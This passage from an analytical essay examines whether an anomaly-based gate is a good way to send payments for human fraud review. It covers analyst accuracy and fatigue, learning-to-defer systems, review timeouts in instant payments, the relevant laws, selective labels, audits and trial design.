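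### Rare fraud, fatigue and the influence of the score

If the gate withholds only cases the classifier would have approved, an analyst who reviews 60 cases a day for the hypothetical firm would see about one fraud a day. With fraud that rare, the analyst might stop looking closely or start to assume that every case is honest.

The two experiments can't show how large this effect is. Recall was higher in 2022, when fraud was rarer, but the analysts had more experience by then and could escalate cases. The 2022 sample also contained far more fraud than the roughly 2% in the invented queue.

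A firm can test its analysts by adding confirmed past frauds to the queue. If they recognise 80 of 100 planted frauds, their estimated recall has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 80% from the 75% break-even. With 1,000 planted frauds, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. The test cases should include unusual frauds, since high recall on familiar ones may not carry over to them.

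An analyst's performance may also change during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that assigns each case to a model or a person, taking into account how many cases the person has already handled. It sets a lower and an upper limit on the person's share of the work. The system handles images rather than payments, but a fraud team could use the same idea to reduce an analyst's caseload late in the day.

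Deference to the classifier is a particular risk with an anomaly gate. The gate might hold the power tools purchase for review because the classifier's fraud probability of 0.04 may be unreliable, but an analyst who sees that probability may approve the payment because of it. The experiments did not test this, because they used payments with middling scores. A cautious firm could ask analysts for a first decision before showing them the score, and record how often they change their minds.

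Advice can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. *ContextBuddy* (2025) is a tool that suggests additional information to analysts investigating network security alerts. In tests, simulated analysts did better with its suggestions, even when they adopted them at random. But in about 15 instances they reversed a correct decision after accepting a suggestion. Real analysts may respond differently.

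Replacing the analyst with a language model does not remove the problem. Sharma tested a language-model agent on 60 cases, half of them fraudulent. The agent investigated each case and gave the correct verdict 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the classifier. It disagreed with the classifier in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, often with a coherent written explanation.

Sharma then tried sending a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the fraud probability was either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. This rule selected two of the 60 cases, and the agent had got both wrong. The agent's accuracy on the other 58 was 67.2%. Sharma designed the rule after seeing the agent's mistakes, so it needs a test on new cases.

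### What an analyst can learn beyond the record

An analyst can beat the classifier either by interpreting the same information better or by finding information the classifier doesn't have. The retailer's analysts see addresses, the items in the order, the customer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. The classifier may already use much of this. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the score did little to improve the analysts' decisions because the classifier relies on the same signals they do.

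When an analyst escalates a case, a senior colleague may do more research or call the customer to ask whether they made the purchase, which can provide new information. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, such a review is much more likely to reach the right decision but takes far more time. They assumed in their calculations that it was always right, so the experiment does not show how accurate it is.

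One call to the customer might settle whether the power tools purchase was fraud. The customer can say that they are renovating a kitchen or, if their card details were stolen, that they bought nothing. The anomaly score then only needs to identify cases worth asking about, without distinguishing fraud from honest but odd behaviour.

But a call can mislead the analyst. A thief who has taken over an account may have changed its phone number, so the call may reach the thief. In a scam, the customer makes the transfer personally and may insist that it is genuine. An analyst who asks only whether the customer authorised the payment will approve the fraud. It is more useful to ask who requested the transfer and whether the customer has met that person.

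Local knowledge helps too. At the Italian bank discussed earlier, branch managers reported suspicious customers whom the transaction data did not reveal. An analyst in a central team usually lacks this knowledge and may need to contact someone who has it.

### Are analysts better on unfamiliar cases?

No experiment seems to have measured whether fraud analysts have a greater advantage over a classifier on unfamiliar transactions than on familiar ones. This is the main gap in the evidence for premise 5. The analysts in both experiments reviewed payments that the classifier had labeled with low confidence, whereas an anomaly gate may withhold payments labeled with high confidence.

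Analysts may do better than the classifier because they can draw on general knowledge. For example, they know that a thief with a new phone may buy power tools because they are easy to resell, even if the training data contains no fraud involving them. A classifier can use this connection only if its features and past cases reveal it. But analysts also learn from past cases, and may approve a new kind of fraud because it doesn't match any they have seen.

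Some new frauds are visible only when several cases are viewed together. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) describes a system that displays financial data as heatmaps, in which analysts can look for small, suspicious clusters. The system found three new types of behaviour, one of which its developers considered very suspicious. This supports showing analysts several similar cases at once, because an analyst who reviews each withheld payment separately might miss the pattern. The result doesn't show how accurately analysts judge individual payments.

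In a direct test, analysts and the classifier would decide the same set of familiar and unfamiliar payments, whose true outcomes are known, and researchers would compare the analysts' advantage in each group. The researchers could hold one type of fraud out of the classifier's training data and use analysts who had not worked on that type. Even if the analysts' advantage were larger on unfamiliar payments, the test would not show whether it was worth their time.

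### How many analysts the gate needs

At six minutes a case, reviewing the 1,078 cases withheld by a gate on every transaction takes about 108 hours. If each analyst has six productive hours a day, the firm needs 18 analysts. A gate on would-be approvals requires 17. At a recall of 80%, each additional fraud that gate stops takes about 6.4 hours of review.

These numbers depend heavily on the time per case. At 51 seconds per case, the average in the 2022 experiment when analysts saw the score, three analysts could handle all 1,078 cases. But 51 seconds is enough to read a screen and rarely enough to reach a customer by phone. The invented firm might therefore have to choose between a quick review that adds little information and a slower one that adds more but requires more analysts.

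The average review time matters more than the typical one, because a few long investigations can take up much of the day. In *PixSim*, a simulator of fraud on instant payments, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) assume a median of six minutes per case, with many longer cases that bring the mean to about 7.2 minutes. At that rate, the 1,078 cases would take 129 hours and require 22 analysts. That staffing leaves no slack for busy periods or for cases an attacker might add on purpose.

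### Choosing who decides each case

An analyst's time is most valuable on cases where the analyst is likely to do better than the classifier. Chow's rule takes no account of how good the analyst is, because it looks only at the classifier's confidence and a fixed cost of review. Learning to defer is a method that also estimates the probability that a person will decide correctly. In its simplest form, it sends a case to an analyst if

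P(analyst is right | x) > max(p, 1 − p),

where x is the transaction and p is the fraud probability.

For the power tools, p is 0.04, so the classifier appears to have a 96% chance of being right. Learning to defer would send the case to an analyst only if it estimated that the analyst was more than 96% likely to be right. It can therefore make the same mistake as Chow's rule when the classifier is confidently wrong.

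Real teams also have limited time, and their members have different strengths. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, propose a system called DeCCaF that takes both into account. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud in each case.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each analyst would decide the case correctly. It learns from past decisions with known outcomes, and needs only one analyst's decision per case.
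3. An optimiser assigns a whole batch of cases to the analysts and the classifier. It maximises the expected number of correct decisions while respecting the number of cases each analyst can take.

To account for costs, the developers give expensive errors more weight when they train the two models.

Assigning the whole batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana has a 90% chance of being right on the first case and 85% on the second, while Ben has 88% and 60%. If the system gives the first case to Ana because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.50. Giving the first case to Ben and the second to Ana raises this to 1.73.

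Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications. These were based on real applications, and 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model first chose suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided them among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. On average, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In one scenario with the standard cost ratio used in the study, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.40 for DeCCaF, 3.63 for an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone.

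DeCCaF did significantly better than both the earlier method and random assignment in five of the six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. The model of the analysts was unreliable when wrongful rejections were given very little weight, since its estimates ranked the analysts' correct and incorrect decisions slightly worse than chance.

These results are better evidence about how to assign cases than about the value of human judgement. The researchers set the simulated analysts' accuracy so that each one's decisions would cost less on average than rejecting every alert. They considered this realistic, but it means the tests can't provide independent evidence that real analysts would help.

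*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset with the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. To generate a decision, the researchers start with the correct answer and reverse it with a probability that depends on the application's details and, for many analysts, on a classifier's score. An application that looks safer to an analyst is less likely to be wrongly rejected but more likely to be wrongly approved. Some analysts follow the score closely, some rely on few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older customers.

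FiFAR also simulates absences and different workloads, so it is useful for testing how a system performs when part of the team is away. But its formula for errors doesn't make the simulated analysts especially good at unfamiliar cases, so a test on FiFAR cannot show whether real analysts have this advantage.

Like the classifier, learning to defer may be unreliable for unfamiliar transactions, because its model of the analysts learns from cases they have already reviewed. A firm could let the anomaly gate choose which transactions to withhold and use DeCCaF only to decide which analyst gets each one. Assigning some cases at random would still be sensible. Alves and colleagues recommend this because an analyst who always gets the hardest cases might otherwise look worse than their colleagues.

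### When reviews expire

A reviewer's correct decision is of little use if the money has already gone. In an article on AI-enabled fraud, the Philadelphia Fed argues that faster payments have left staff less time to verify a transaction, and that firms need ways to gain time before serious damage occurs.

PixSim simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, with a rule that lets each transfer through, blocks it, or holds it for an analyst. If no analyst decides within 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night, the transfer goes through. Stolen money is then hard to recover because criminals quickly move it to other accounts. In 2025, Brazil's official recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the value that customers had successfully disputed.

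Zeimarani and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which transfers to hold for review. One uses fixed cutoffs to hold transfers with high fraud scores and block those with the highest. Another holds fewer transfers as the queue gets longer and never blocks one without a review. The table shows how much of the victims' money was lost and what share of reviews expired.

| Rule | Money lost, six analysts | Money lost, three analysts | Reviews expired, six analysts | Reviews expired, three analysts |
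|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 79% | 79% | – | – |
| Fixed cutoffs | 12% | 32% | 2% | 77% |
| Hold fewer when the queue is long | 22% | 31% | 1% | 12% |

With six analysts, the fixed cutoffs were clearly better than the queue-sensitive rule, partly because automatic blocking takes no review time. With three, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test with four analysts, the queue-sensitive rule initially seemed better, but ten new simulations did not confirm this.

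Staff schedules also affected how many reviews expired. Under the fixed cutoffs, 52% expired when the number of analysts was constant throughout the day, but only 2% expired when the same total hours followed the daily pattern of transfers. A firm that calculates its needs from the daily total, as in the 18-analyst estimate, may have enough hours but at the wrong times.

The absolute losses may be too low. The simulator applies the same rule at every bank, and simulated criminals may be easier to detect than real ones. The researchers also assumed that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the victim makes the payment, and wrongly refuse 3% of honest transfers. The rules use fraud scores rather than anomaly scores, but a fixed percentile cutoff also does not account for the queue, so an anomaly gate could have the same problem.

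Expired reviews are especially harmful if the gate covers every transaction. Suppose 52% of the hypothetical firm's withheld cases expire and go through automatically, and reviewers catch 80% of the fraud in the rest. The firm would then stop 121 frauds, compared with 150 for the classifier alone. To stop more than 150, it could let no more than about 6% of reviews expire. If the gate withheld only transactions the classifier would approve, the firm would still stop 158 frauds with 52% of reviews expiring.

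A simple remedy is to apply the classifier's original decision when the time for review runs out, instead of approving every case. A gate on every transaction would then stop about 152 frauds even if 52% of reviews expired. Before the permitted hold ends, the system would have to refuse the payments that the classifier would have declined.

### What the law allows and requires

Review time depends on the country and the type of payment. Under Brazil's rules, as Zeimarani and colleagues describe them, the payer's bank can hold a suspicious Pix transfer for the 30 or 60 minutes used in the simulator, and the recipient's bank can place a precautionary block on the money for up to 72 hours. The recipient's bank thus has much more time to investigate, but it may know less about the payer.

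Since September 2025, a bank in Brazil that has marked a customer for fraud, or accepted a report against them, must reject all of that customer's Pix transfers except refunds. Rules issued on 18 September 2026 require a well-founded suspicion for such a mark and let the customer contest it and get a decision within seven days. A high anomaly score alone would be a weak basis for marking a customer.

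UK rules that took effect in October 2024 allow a payment provider to delay certain transfers by up to four business days. The provider must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. The delay gives analysts time to investigate. But the fact that a transfer is unusual may not be reasonable grounds by itself, so the provider may need other evidence to delay a withheld case.

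The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant transfers in euros to reach the recipient within ten seconds of the bank receiving the order. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send such transfers since October 2025. Ten seconds is long enough to compute an anomaly score but not to phone a customer, so an anomaly gate on these transfers would usually have to refuse a transfer or let it through.

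Refusing every withheld transfer would be expensive. If all the payments in the invented example were instant transfers, a gate on would-be approvals would refuse 998 honest ones to stop 20 frauds. At the costs assumed earlier, this would lose 998 units to save 200. A bank could instead warn the customer or ask for further confirmation before accepting the order, but that is a different safeguard from manual review.

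Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

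Whether refusing a payment is significant enough to call for human involvement probably depends on the circumstances. Declining a coffee purchase has less effect than blocking a rent payment or an entire account. An anomaly gate does not remove the issue, because the classifier still declines many payments on its own. In withheld cases, an analyst who routinely confirms the classifier's score may not be providing meaningful involvement. To make a real decision, the analyst needs enough time, relevant information and the authority to overrule the system.

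## Whether the gate is the best use of the reviews

A fair comparison of the gate with other rules for selecting payments to review gives every rule the same analysts and the same number of reviews. All the rules compared here choose from payments that the classifier would approve.

### Five payments and one review

Suppose five payments arrive and an analyst has time to review one. The expected loss from approving a payment is its fraud probability times its amount.

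| Payment | Amount (euros) | Fraud probability | Anomaly score | Expected loss (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 60 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Phone sent to a new address | 400 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 160 |
| Gift cards | 300 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 90 |
| Power tools | 900 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 36 |
| Furniture | 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 200 |

Each rule relies on a different assumption about where a review does the most good.

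| Rule | Payment reviewed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any, with a 20% chance each | None |
| Middling classifier score | Phone | The fraud probabilities are right, and all missed frauds cost the same |
| Highest anomaly score | Power tools | The classifier makes its worst errors on unusual payments |
| Mixture (sum of the ranks on both scores) | Gift cards | Both rankings deserve equal weight |
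| Highest expected loss | Furniture | The fraud probabilities are right, and the loss grows with the amount |

With a decision threshold of 0.50, the would-be approvals that score closest to 0.50 are also the ones with the highest fraud probability, so the second rule is the same as reviewing the most suspicious approvals.

The furniture is the better choice for review if the classifier is right about both payments. The power tools are better if their true fraud probability is above 200/900, or 22%, which is 5.6 times the classifier's estimate. The gate is therefore the better use of reviews only if the classifier underestimates fraud in unusual payments by enough to outweigh the differences in amount.

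More generally, the expected benefit of a review is

q × s × v − (1 − q) × f × g − r.

Here q is the true fraud probability, v is the amount, and s is the chance that the analyst recognises a fraud. The analyst wrongly rejects an honest payment with probability f, at a cost of g, and each review costs r. The best rule is to review the payments with the highest benefit, but a firm doesn't know q.

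The firm can estimate q from past reviews. If 2% of withheld cases turned out to be fraudulent and the classifier's average probability for them was 0.5%, the firm could multiply the classifier's probability for such cases by four. The expected loss on the power tools would then be 144 euros, still less than on the furniture. This correction makes the anomaly score part of an expected-loss ranking, so the firm no longer needs a separate gate. However, the firm can't use past reviews to estimate the right multiplier for a type of fraud that has never occurred.

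A gate can also use a lower cutoff for large payments. If 5% of payments are above 500 euros, a firm could withhold 10.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, which is still 1% of all payments. This gate would probably catch fewer frauds but save more money, although fraudsters could respond by splitting large payments into small ones.

### Measuring what the reviews achieve

Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023), in *Value Detection Rate*, formally define a measure that the payments industry already used:

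value detection rate = value of the frauds inspected / value of all frauds.

Suppose the payments for the phone and the power tools, worth 1,300 euros in total, are both fraudulent. The value detection rate is 31% for the middling-score rule, 69% for the anomaly rule and zero for the expected-loss rule. The first two rules tie on the number of frauds detected, with one out of two each. Five payments are far too few to rank the rules, but the example shows how the choice of measure can change the result.

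The difference between counts and values can be large in real data. In Deng's experiments, fraud's share of the approved value was about three times its share of the approved payments in one set of card transactions. In a set of blockchain transactions, its share of the value was about 1/23 of its share of the count.

Dervovic and colleagues at JP Morgan compared ranking payments by fraud probability alone with ranking them by probability times amount, using two public datasets based on real payments. With the same classifier and the same share of payments inspected, the second ranking captured more fraudulent money over a wide range of inspection budgets. This is good evidence for taking amounts into account, but the test did not include an anomaly score.

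The measure also counts every inspected fraud as caught. A better measure for a team with limited time is the fraud value that analysts actually stop, divided by the number of reviews. Even that ignores honest customers, so a firm also needs the total cost:

total cost = missed fraud + wrongful rejections + delays to honest customers + reviews.

The earlier estimate that a gate on payments the classifier would approve saves 28 units a day leaves out the cost of delay. The gate delays 998 honest payments a day, so a cost of about 0.03 units per delay, only 3% of the assumed cost of a wrongful rejection, would cancel the saving.

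Review time can also differ between rules. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) recommends investigating cases from the same attack together, such as those from one internet address. If one rule selects 50 payments from a single attack and another selects 50 unrelated payments, the first set may take much less time to review.

Finally, the firm should report results separately for known and new types of fraud. Suppose one rule stops 20 known frauds and 1 new one, while another stops 12 known frauds and 6 new ones. The first stops more fraud today, but the second may be better if the new type is about to spread. To make this comparison on past data, the firm must leave a type of fraud out of training and treat it as new.

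### Comparisons at an equal budget

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) is the closest comparison on real card payments. The data were 12 million transactions over 60 days from the payments company Worldline. Each simulated day, investigators checked 100 cases, and the classifier learned from the results. Under the standard rule, they checked the 100 transactions with the highest fraud probabilities.

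The researchers then replaced five of the 100 with other choices. Random transactions made the results significantly worse, and so did transactions selected by an anomaly score based on principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. Transactions with the most uncertain classifier scores did not improve the results. In a related test on whole cards, only 0.35% of cards with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent, compared with 62% of cards with scores above 0.99.

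These results are evidence against spending scarce reviews on anomalies, but they aren't conclusive. Five reviews a day for 60 days is 300 reviews, and at the dataset's fraud rate of about 0.2%, 300 random transactions would contain 0.6 frauds on average, too few to train a classifier well. The researchers also did not hold out a type of fraud, so the test could not measure the gate's main supposed advantage. In the web-attack experiment described earlier, adding an anomaly score within a fixed budget helped with one new attack family and hurt with another.

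A firm could divide the reviews among selection rules based on each rule's results. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) describes an algorithm that keeps a probability for each rule and adjusts it according to the rewards from that rule's choices. Each probability has a lower limit, so the algorithm never drops a rule completely. That limit would matter for an anomaly gate, which might find nothing for months and then be the first rule to find a new kind of fraud.

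No published study seems to have compared the full arrangement with another rule on live payments, using the same number of reviews for both. The Italian bank's live results, discussed earlier, are for accounts rather than payments and include no comparison with a classifier.

### Outcomes that stay hidden or arrive late

Past data can't easily fill this gap, because a firm's decisions affect which outcomes it later sees. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) describe this problem, known as selective labels, and explain that a purchase can prove fraudulent only if the system does not decline it.

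| Decision | What the firm learns |
|---|---|
| Automatic decline | Usually nothing, unless the customer complains |
| Approval without review | Fraud, if someone reports it later |
| Approval by an analyst | The analyst's opinion, then any later report |
| Rejection by an analyst | The analyst's opinion, or the customer's answer if the analyst calls |

If the system declines an honest customer's payment, the customer may use another card. The firm may then record the declined payment as a prevented fraud, which makes the classifier's mistake look like a correct decision.

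Reports of fraud on approved payments take time. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that cardholders first have to notice the misuse and then dispute the charge with their bank. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. At that pace, after one day the invented firm would know about only nine of the 30 frauds it had approved without review. If it retrained its classifier then, the other 21 would count as legitimate.

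*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their card statements, so the absence of a complaint does not prove that a payment was legitimate.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes delay from bias. If the delay and which labels arrive are independent of the classifier's decision and the true label, performance estimates are only out of date. If the decision or the true label affects what the firm observes, the estimates are biased. Both affect it in fraud data, because the firm doesn't learn whether declined transactions were fraudulent, and only fraud leads to a report.

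A firm can still apply several selection rules to last year's approved payments and count how much reported fraud each would have sent to analysts. This tests the rules but not how well the analysts judge payments, and it leaves out fraud that nobody reported. Leitão and colleagues also mention comparing decision systems by how many payments they decline and how many frauds they miss, neither of which requires knowing whether the declined payments were fraudulent.

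### Why random audits are slow

A random audit sends some payments to analysts regardless of their scores. It can reveal fraud that neither model flags. If the analysts judge the audited payments correctly, it also gives an unbiased estimate of how much fraud the system misses.

In the invented example with a gate on would-be approvals, the system approves about 98,800 payments a day without review, of which 30 are fraudulent. The expected number of frauds in 100 daily audits is

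100 × 30 / 98,800 ≈ 0.03,

or one in about 33 days. Even after 33 days, there is a 37% chance of having found none. An estimate with a relative error of about 20% needs roughly 25 frauds, which would take more than two years.

*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that the share of fraud found by random inspection rises only in proportion to the number of inspections. The invented firm would therefore need about 3,300 random audits a day to find one fraud, three times as many reviews as the gate requires.

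Audits are more useful when fraud is common. In one of Deng's examples, based on online purchases, 6,643 simulated audits found 85 frauds. At the invented firm's fraud rate, the same number of audits would find two.

Deng also measured how audits compete with other reviews. His method allows automatic approval only when past audits support it, and sends everything else to analysts. On the online purchases, with results arriving after three days, auditing 5% of payments left analysts 27.0% of all payments to review. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified more automatic approvals. Auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits took so much time.

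Even a large audit describes the past. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fraud changes, the available evidence cannot limit the current risk. Two situations can look identical in all the data collected so far, yet none of today's automatic approvals are fraudulent in one and all of them are in the other. His method therefore adds an allowance for the age of the evidence:

upper estimate of past risk + maximum daily change × average age ≤ permitted risk.

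In the example with 6,643 audits, the upper estimate of the risk was 1.906%, the limit was 2%, and the audits were 15.2 days old on average. The evidence would support automatic approval only if the risk could not have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day since the audits. A new fraud method could easily raise it faster than that.

### Retraining on reviewed cases

Reviews can have lasting value if the classifier learns about new kinds of fraud from them. Once analysts have confirmed several frauds involving power tools, the classifier may begin to catch similar ones without review. The gate's benefit then includes catching those later frauds.

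Carcillo and colleagues describe a design by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2018) that combines quick feedback from investigators with slower reports from customers. One classifier learns from recently investigated alerts and another from older transactions whose outcomes are mostly known. The final fraud probability is a weighted average of the two:

p = w × p(delayed) + (1 − w) × p(feedback).

For the power tools, suppose the delayed classifier gives 0.04, the feedback classifier gives 0.60 after the recent frauds, and w is 0.5. The combined probability is then 0.32, which is below the decline threshold but high enough for a score band to send the payment to an analyst.

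#### Unrepresentative cases

Withheld cases are an unrepresentative sample of payments. In the invented example, about 2% of them are fraudulent, ten times the rate among all payments. Nearly all the legitimate ones are unusual, so training a classifier only on withheld cases would give it little information about ordinary payments.

In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated a similar problem with insurance claims. Each claim had two features with values from 0 to 1, and both features had a true weight of 1 in the fraud model. An insurer that always investigated the claim with the highest predicted fraud probability kept choosing claims with both features at 1. From these claims, the insurer could learn only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit as well as 1 and 1. The estimates were still wrong after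 1,000 investigations.

When the insurer chose claims at random but gave more suspicious ones a higher chance of being chosen, the estimates approached the true weights. The simulation used a simple model of the correct form, so it does not show how much randomness a real fraud team needs. An anomaly gate would also choose more varied cases than the insurer did, but it would leave the opposite gap, with no labels from the crowded middle of the data.

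A standard remedy for unequal selection is to weight each case by 1 divided by its chance of review. A payment below the gate's cutoff has no chance of review, so no weight can make up for its absence. If the firm also audits 100 random payments a day, each audited payment gets a weight of 988, while a withheld case has a weight of 1. The weighted sample is more representative, but a single fraud among the audits counts as 988 frauds, which makes the result unstable. The firm can limit the weights, but this adds some bias.

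Carcillo and colleagues found a remedy that needs no extra reviews. Each day, they added 1,000 random unreviewed transactions to the training data and labelled them all as genuine. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, only about two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. The added data improved precision among the 100 highest-ranked transactions by 5.84%. This method gives the classifier more ordinary payments to learn from, but it can't reveal fraud that looks ordinary, and it labels any such fraud in the sample as genuine.

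The firm needs separate test data whatever the training method. Tax and colleagues suggest setting decision thresholds with a control group or another unbiased source when automatic blocks hide outcomes. The firm should keep these cases out of training and use them only after late fraud reports have arrived.

#### Analysts' errors

Even a small error rate can make most of the fraud labels wrong, because most reviewed payments are honest. If analysts recognise 80% of frauds and wrongly reject 3% of honest payments, they label 46 of the 1,018 cases as fraud each day. Of those 46, 16 are frauds and 30, or 65%, are honest payments. The effect resembles that of the poisoned labels discussed earlier, but without an attacker.

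An analyst's mistake is harder to correct when it blocks an honest payment than when it lets a fraud through. A customer may report a fraud that was approved, which lets the firm fix the label, but a rejected payment never goes through and its wrong label may remain. A classifier retrained on such labels could learn to decline honest but unusual customers, and blocking their payments would hide the evidence that they were honest. The firm can reduce this risk by training on rejections only after the cardholder confirms the fraud.

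### A trial with withheld cases

A firm could measure the gate's value by letting the classifier's decision stand for a random sample of the withheld cases. Suppose the gate withholds some payments that the classifier would approve, and the firm samples 10% of those withheld. Each day, the system would approve about 102 automatically and analysts would review the other 916. Because the sample is random, the two groups should contain similar payments.

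The trial also avoids the selective-labels problem. With the error rates above, analysts would reject about 41 payments a day, and customers would later report about four frauds that the analysts had approved. These numbers alone don't show how many rejections were mistakes. But later reports from the automatically approved group would show that about 2% of withheld payments are fraudulent, so the reviewed group should contain about 18 frauds. If analysts approved four of them, they stopped about 14, and the other 27 rejections were of honest payments.

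Over 100 days, the system would automatically approve about 10,180 withheld payments, including 200 frauds, 160 of which analysts would have stopped. At the costs assumed earlier, the extra fraud would cost the firm 1,600 units. The firm would save 1,018 units on reviews and 300 on wrongful rejections, so the trial would cost 282 units overall. This is one tenth of what the gate would have saved in that time, though if the gate were losing money, the trial would save money.

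This design compares the gate only with the classifier alone. To compare it with an expected-loss ranking, the firm could assign customers at random to one rule or the other and review the same number of payments in each group. Assigning customers rather than individual payments keeps repeated frauds on one card in the same group. If the gate would miss 34 frauds a day across all customers and the ranking would miss 30, the difference with half the customers in each group would be two frauds a day. It would take about a month for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A comparison of money lost would probably take longer, because a few large frauds can dominate the total.

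Either trial might miss the gate's main benefit if no new type of fraud appears during those months, because the results would then mostly reflect known fraud. The firm could run a small trial continuously, but this would prolong the harm to customers from fraudulent payments approved during it.

That harm limits which payments the firm can ethically approve at random. It should exclude a payment if it has specific evidence of fraud or a legal duty to stop it, or if the payment is large enough to cause serious hardship. It should also refund every loss caused by the trial and decide in advance what level of loss will end it. These exclusions make the trial safer, but the trial then provides no evidence about the excluded payments, for which a review may matter most.
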